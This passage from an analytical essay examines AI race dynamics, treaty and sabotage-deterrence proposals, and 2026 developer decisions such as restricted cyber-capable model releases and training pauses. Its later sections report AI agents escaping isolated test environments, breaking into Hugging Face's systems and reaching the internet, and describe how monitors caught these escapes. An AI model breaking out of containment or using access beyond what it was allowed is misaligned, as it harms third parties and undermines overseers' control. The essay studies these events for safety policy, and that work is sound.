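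A prohibition might also be hard to sustain for that long. If the 50% chance of breakdown in ten years applied to it too, and the risk stayed the same every year, it would have an 18% chance of lasting 25 years and a 3% chance of lasting 50. It might hold better than Plan A, since nobody would be building up huge stocks of chips, or it might fail sooner because people grew tired of going without new AI.

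One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested making collapse less dangerous by destroying the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. The reader estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, during which countries could negotiate again. A Plan A author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give its owner a much bigger advantage if nobody else had advanced AI.

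The two camps disagree most about whether AI can help with alignment. Plan A predicts that a long halt at today's level would waste effort on systems unlike the ones that will matter later. Scher and colleagues reply that an early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem, and that a stronger one may be too dangerous to use. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, according to thezvi. But he doesn't think Plan A would be hopeless, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down.

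Neither agreement helps a company much if it first considers the idea with only a few months left. Scher and colleagues recommend starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and Plan A allows for a crude emergency deal that governments improve later. Both require most of the preparation to happen before the AGI exists.

### Pacing without a treaty

Companies could start with smaller steps, such as letting independent evaluators work inside them, as the METR researcher recommends on Planned Obsolescence, or agreeing among themselves to slow down.

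Evaluators could start work within weeks. They don't slow anyone down by themselves, but they could make a slowdown easier to trust by confirming that a competitor hadn't secretly abandoned it. To do this, they must be free to report what they see. Planned Obsolescence recounts that in METR's first trial of the idea, one employee spent three weeks inside a company and had to avoid showing what he knew in meetings with his own manager.

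An agreement between American companies to slow down could add several months to the window. The companies only weeks behind the leader would no longer close it, so it might last about half a year, until the best Chinese developers caught up. Any American company that refused to join could still close it earlier.

### Why would a state strike first?

A rival that expects to lose the race may use force. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers, the commitment problem, is that a state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell's later work shows that large, rapid shifts in power are especially dangerous.

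An invented example shows why. Two countries share a benefit worth 10 in total, spread evenly over ten years. A war costs each of them 1, and the winner takes whatever benefit is left. One country would win a war today with a probability of 70%. Its rival is about to get AGI, which will reduce that to 10% next year. By attacking now, the country can expect

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

Both countries would rather split the benefit 65 to 35 for the whole ten years than fight. The declining country would get 6.5, and its rival would get 3.5 instead of the 2 it can expect from a war. But next year the rival will be strong enough to demand a new split. To avoid a war at that point, the rival will give up at most 0.1 × 9 + 1 = 1.9. Even if the declining country receives everything in the first year, its total is no more than 2.9, so it attacks.

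If the rival's chance of winning were going to fall only to 60%, it would be willing to give up as much as 6.4 next year, and the two could find a peaceful split. In this example, the attack becomes unavoidable when that chance drops below about 44%. A slow, shared rise in capability is therefore safer than a sudden lead, even if both end at the same level. Plan A would help by keeping the two countries fairly equal. But if the plan collapsed, its extra chips could allow a huge shift within days, and each government would have a reason to break the deal before the other did.

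A state will strike for this reason only if it believes that AGI would be decisive and that an attack would stop it. Both beliefs could be wrong. The United States expected to lose its atomic monopoly and still didn't start a preventive war. An attack on a data centre may achieve little if copies of the model exist elsewhere.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and expecting this should deter every state from trying. To keep the threat from escalating, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see some of what happens inside.

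Deterrence by threat of sabotage could begin sooner than a treaty because it requires only good intelligence and the means to disrupt a project, not an agreement between rivals. It could also fail more suddenly. A government has to judge from outside whether a rival is training an ordinary product or making a bid for dominance. It may act too late if it waits for certainty, or attack a project that was no threat if it acts on suspicion. A state that fears sabotage may also hide its work, which makes its rivals more suspicious.

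A developer that seeks a decisive advantage to gain time can therefore end up with less. Suppose a rival would deploy after 12 months on average, and a new military AI programme slows it enough to double that to 24. The programme also frightens the rival's government, which now has a one-in-twelve chance of attacking in any month. The monthly chance that something ends the window is then

1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8,

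so the window lasts eight months on average instead of twelve. The programme gains time only if it adds less than about a 4% monthly chance of attack, and less than that if the frightened rival also speeds up its own work.

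## What did developers do with their head starts in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. By the company's account, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. This limited release is not what we would expect if competition crowds out careful ordering, because a company with close rivals should then sell its best model as soon as it works.

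### Defenders first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It didn't plan to release the model to the public, because Anthropic still lacked safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model first.

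Finding software flaws is a fairly suitable task for a possibly misaligned system because people can check the results. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed about 91% as real and 62% as serious. The task still carries risk because a system that can find a flaw may also be able to exploit it.

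Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations joined the project in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need tools this good. About 200 of them, at most one in a thousand, had such tools.

The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. But the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

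The backlog of unfixed flaws grew over the summer. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, less than 1% of the flaws the model had found. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers were fixing about 35 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need five years to fix the 2,096 flaws they knew about but hadn't fixed.

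The true pace of fixes is probably faster. Anthropic believes it misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and the ledger seems to leave out the partners' repairs to their own software. Companies can also work much faster on code they control. Using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project a fantastic PR move. He objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. His second objection matters more here, because if other models were just as good, Anthropic had little head start to give away. The evidence against it is that Mythos Preview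 was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated network attacks. The Firefox result doesn't help settle the question, because it compares Mythos Preview only with an older Anthropic model.

### How long did the advantage last?

In April Anthropic predicted only that similar capabilities would spread before long. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview "within 6 to 12 months", possibly without safeguards against misuse.

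OpenAI was much quicker than that. UK AISI had already named both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among April's big jumps in cyber capability. By June a restricted version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 85.6% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, according to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival had lasted less than three months, though a two-point difference on one benchmark doesn't prove that OpenAI was ahead.

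Defenders kept their advantage after OpenAI arrived, because OpenAI offered its model only to trusted users and began its own effort to patch open-source software. A rival that catches up doesn't end the time for protective work if it is careful too, and here competition brought a second company to that work. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each also had a commercial reason to look capable and responsible.

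An open-weight model with the same skills would be more dangerous, because nobody could control who used it. In July, Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months, which would make it roughly as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models of March or April. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so the estimate is too coarse to show whether GLM-5.3 had matched it.

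Even a weaker open model can use published fixes to work out attacks, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Each fix for a flaw that Glasswing finds therefore helps attackers a little until users install the update. The defenders had perhaps half a year before open models came close, but their list of repairs could take much longer to finish.

### OpenAI holds back one skill

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August with its next model, Astra. Its rules define a "critical" cyber capability as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out this capability in Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.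 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" classification on September 1, making Astra the first model the company had placed at this level.

OpenAI decided to release the model but limit its full cyber abilities to a small group. Fortune (2026) reported that this group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI planned to admit more users once it was confident that Astra would help defenders without helping attackers too much. The release was already a few weeks late.

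For everyone else, safety depended partly on Astra refusing dangerous requests. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that in OpenAI's tests, where people try to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined attacker can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added limits on risky accounts and monitoring of what the model does.

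Anthropic also widened access, but more slowly, and it probably gave up more sales. On October 6, six months after launching Glasswing, it opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its best models. By then both companies were mainly sorting users by how much they trusted them.

Restricting who can use a model works well against criminals but does much less about misalignment. If a model secretly pursues its own aims, giving it to an honest power company may make matters worse, because it could do more damage there. OpenAI told Axios that its extra safety work was also meant to stop Astra from taking unauthorised actions on its own (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

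The US government also intervened in deployment decisions, issuing an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though a later version, Mythos 5.1, was available in October.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Both companies had also written down how competitors could affect their precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, previously committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

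Anthropic kept a narrower promise for when it is ahead. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

It makes a different promise for when its competitors are careful. Together the two leave a gap:

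| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it has promised |
| --- | --- |
| None will soon have a comparable model | To delay until the risk is contained or its lead is no longer significant |
| All who have one, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| One is close, and its precautions are weak or unknown | Nothing that requires a delay |

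The situation in the bottom row makes careful ordering hardest and may also be the most common. Anthropic sets no number of months for a "significant lead", but a company seven weeks ahead could hardly have clear evidence that nobody will catch up soon. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. In effect, its promise to use a lead for safety applies only to long leads.

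Those options include a pause, which Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" even where nothing requires one. If the danger from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that danger anyway, it must publish its reasoning, including a comparison with those rivals. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

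The promise to delay also has a high threshold. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Hacking skill does not count, so this rule alone would not have kept Mythos Preview from the public. In July Anthropic added that a model does not meet the speed test if AI tools greatly accelerate research but other obstacles keep overall progress constant. For example, if progress without AI would have fallen to half its old speed and AI doubles it, the overall speed is unchanged and the model does not meet the test.

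An Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for rewriting the company's scaling policy defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic could always revise its rules if others did not adopt similar ones, but the post admits that the company had let people believe it was binding itself. One critic replied that if the promise had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written that in the old policy. The new version is more honest about what Anthropic would do under pressure. But the embarrassment of publicly breaking an unconditional promise was one of the few things that might have held the company to it.

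OpenAI's rule dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* considers what to do if another company releases a system with dangerous capabilities "without instituting comparable safeguards". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only on these conditions:

- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
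- OpenAI will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It will "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".
- It will "share information to validate this claim".

These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming less careful than its competitor, but they may still let it weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 40%. Attackers will mostly use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that weakening its safeguards to stop only 60% adds little risk overall. A third company could then use the same argument. The rule includes no condition for restoring the stricter safeguards later.

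OpenAI also missed a deadline it had set itself without pressure from any rival. In its 2025 framework, it said it expected to update the rules again before it had a model with critical capabilities. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was still rewriting them in August 2026, two weeks before it put Astra in that category.

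### When training stopped

OpenAI announced stricter precautions that August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes them to Astra's results and an incident in July. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI stopped work several times over the following months, and much of what it stopped was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour:

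| What OpenAI stopped | Why | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The July incident and Astra's cyber results | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of this kind | The same | Until August 28 |
| Astra work in environments that were not secure enough | Astra's cyber results | Until it had upgraded each environment |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on September 20 | 11 days |
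| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its safety standards | Still held back on November 18 |

The figure of 11 days comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments after finding evidence that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

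The dates make these pauses look more like responses to accidents than steps in a plan. A more careful order would have put the monitoring in place before the hacking test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI later ran the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. That is a lot of money at OpenAI's scale, but it would have been a modest expense for preventing the attack.

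The September incident went better. Isolation failed again when a model exploited a mistake in the network settings to get out, but the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person was looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI still stopped its most capable models, although it had already caught the problem and could have tried to fix the settings and carry on. This is some of the better evidence that OpenAI would accept a delay.

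### Did rivals gain?

The two training pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days, about half the seven weeks that a typical leading model has stayed ahead. This total probably overstates what OpenAI gave up, because it continued smaller training runs in August. But it also admitted that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays, some of which will last longer than the pauses.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. By October 6 Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. But rivals would have been working on new models anyway, and Anthropic must have done most of the work on these before OpenAI's September pause began. We can't tell whether the pauses helped competitors without knowing how close those competitors would have been had there been no pauses. The effect of a few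 lost weeks of training also may not show until the next generation of models.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there". That standard does not depend on rivals. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, said there was an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. He seems to have seen competitors as a reason to improve safety faster.

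OpenAI made some of these emergency measures routine in the autumn. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a large reinforcement-learning run is safe before continuing it. By November, a model had to pass a safety review at each of three stages: training in isolation without live internet access, use by OpenAI's employees, and use by customers. The company could also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. It acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

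This is an ordering of the settings a system works in, and a system can do very different jobs in each setting. Some of the most sensitive work comes before the last stage, when customers get access. At the second stage, employees may let a model use the company's code, messages and internal infrastructure. Anthropic's policy identifies this kind of internal use as the most likely place for near-term sabotage, because the model could influence how the company trains and tests its successors.

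### What did the companies use their own systems for?

Programming was the main early use. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, but that figure covers the whole company and doesn't separate code for safety research from code for products or better models.

In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence. Its policy now requires it to report on the risks of any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

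The decision to start with programming reveals little about the companies' motives. A cautious developer might have chosen it because people can run code and test it, and a developer that cared only about profit might have chosen it because code sells and speeds up work on the next model. How the companies supervised their systems is more informative. A developer that wanted to learn how far it could trust its system would read much of what the system did, but Anthropic's staff were reading only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitors flagged.

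Both companies also used AI for security quite early. Anthropic had Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, including some that its own infrastructure depends on. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated environments, and expects AI to do most of its security work soon. AI systems also investigate alarms about other AI systems. The plans for a lead of several months put security in the top category alongside safety research, so this early security work fits them fairly well.

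The share that goes to alignment research is much harder to find. OpenAI's monitoring gives a rough idea of how much computing power one kind of safety work uses. For every 100 units the monitored models use, monitoring takes another 20, or about a sixth of the combined total. But monitoring a misaligned model does not make it aligned. OpenAI also promised more computing power for understanding how its systems reason and act, which could help with alignment.

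OpenAI did put safety research first in one decision in August. It had too few secure environments for all its paused work, and it gave priority to moving safety and alignment research into them. Other teams had to wait, regardless of how valuable their products were. This is a small example, but a company that used its lead for safety would have to make this kind of choice repeatedly.

### How far do these cases reach?

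Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is enough to disprove the claim that close rivals always force a company to release its best model at once, but one refusal doesn't show how often companies give in. Even five independent decisions to hold back wouldn't establish that rate, because a company that gives in 45% of the time would still hold back all five times in about one of every 20 such series.

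The real decisions are weaker evidence than that. They come from two companies that faced similar risks in the same few months and learned from each other's accidents. Most of the details come from the companies themselves, which have much more reason to announce a pause than to announce that they considered one and went ahead. Outsiders can't count the delays that safety staff asked for and didn't get.

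Developers also have unusually strong incentives to be cautious in cybersecurity. Customers want better defences, and a company whose model attacks someone else's computers attracts immediate attention. Banks and software companies will pay for access to a model that is held back for defenders. They would be much less willing to pay for six months of research into whether the next model is scheming, especially if the current one seems to work perfectly.

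Above all, the companies have not yet faced the competitor they fear most, a reckless developer that pushes ahead while careful ones pause. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation, the one behind its new rule, "has not yet arisen". When OpenAI matched Mythos, it restricted its model too. A harder test will come if someone publishes the weights of a model that is just as good at hacking while a more careful company is still holding back its own.
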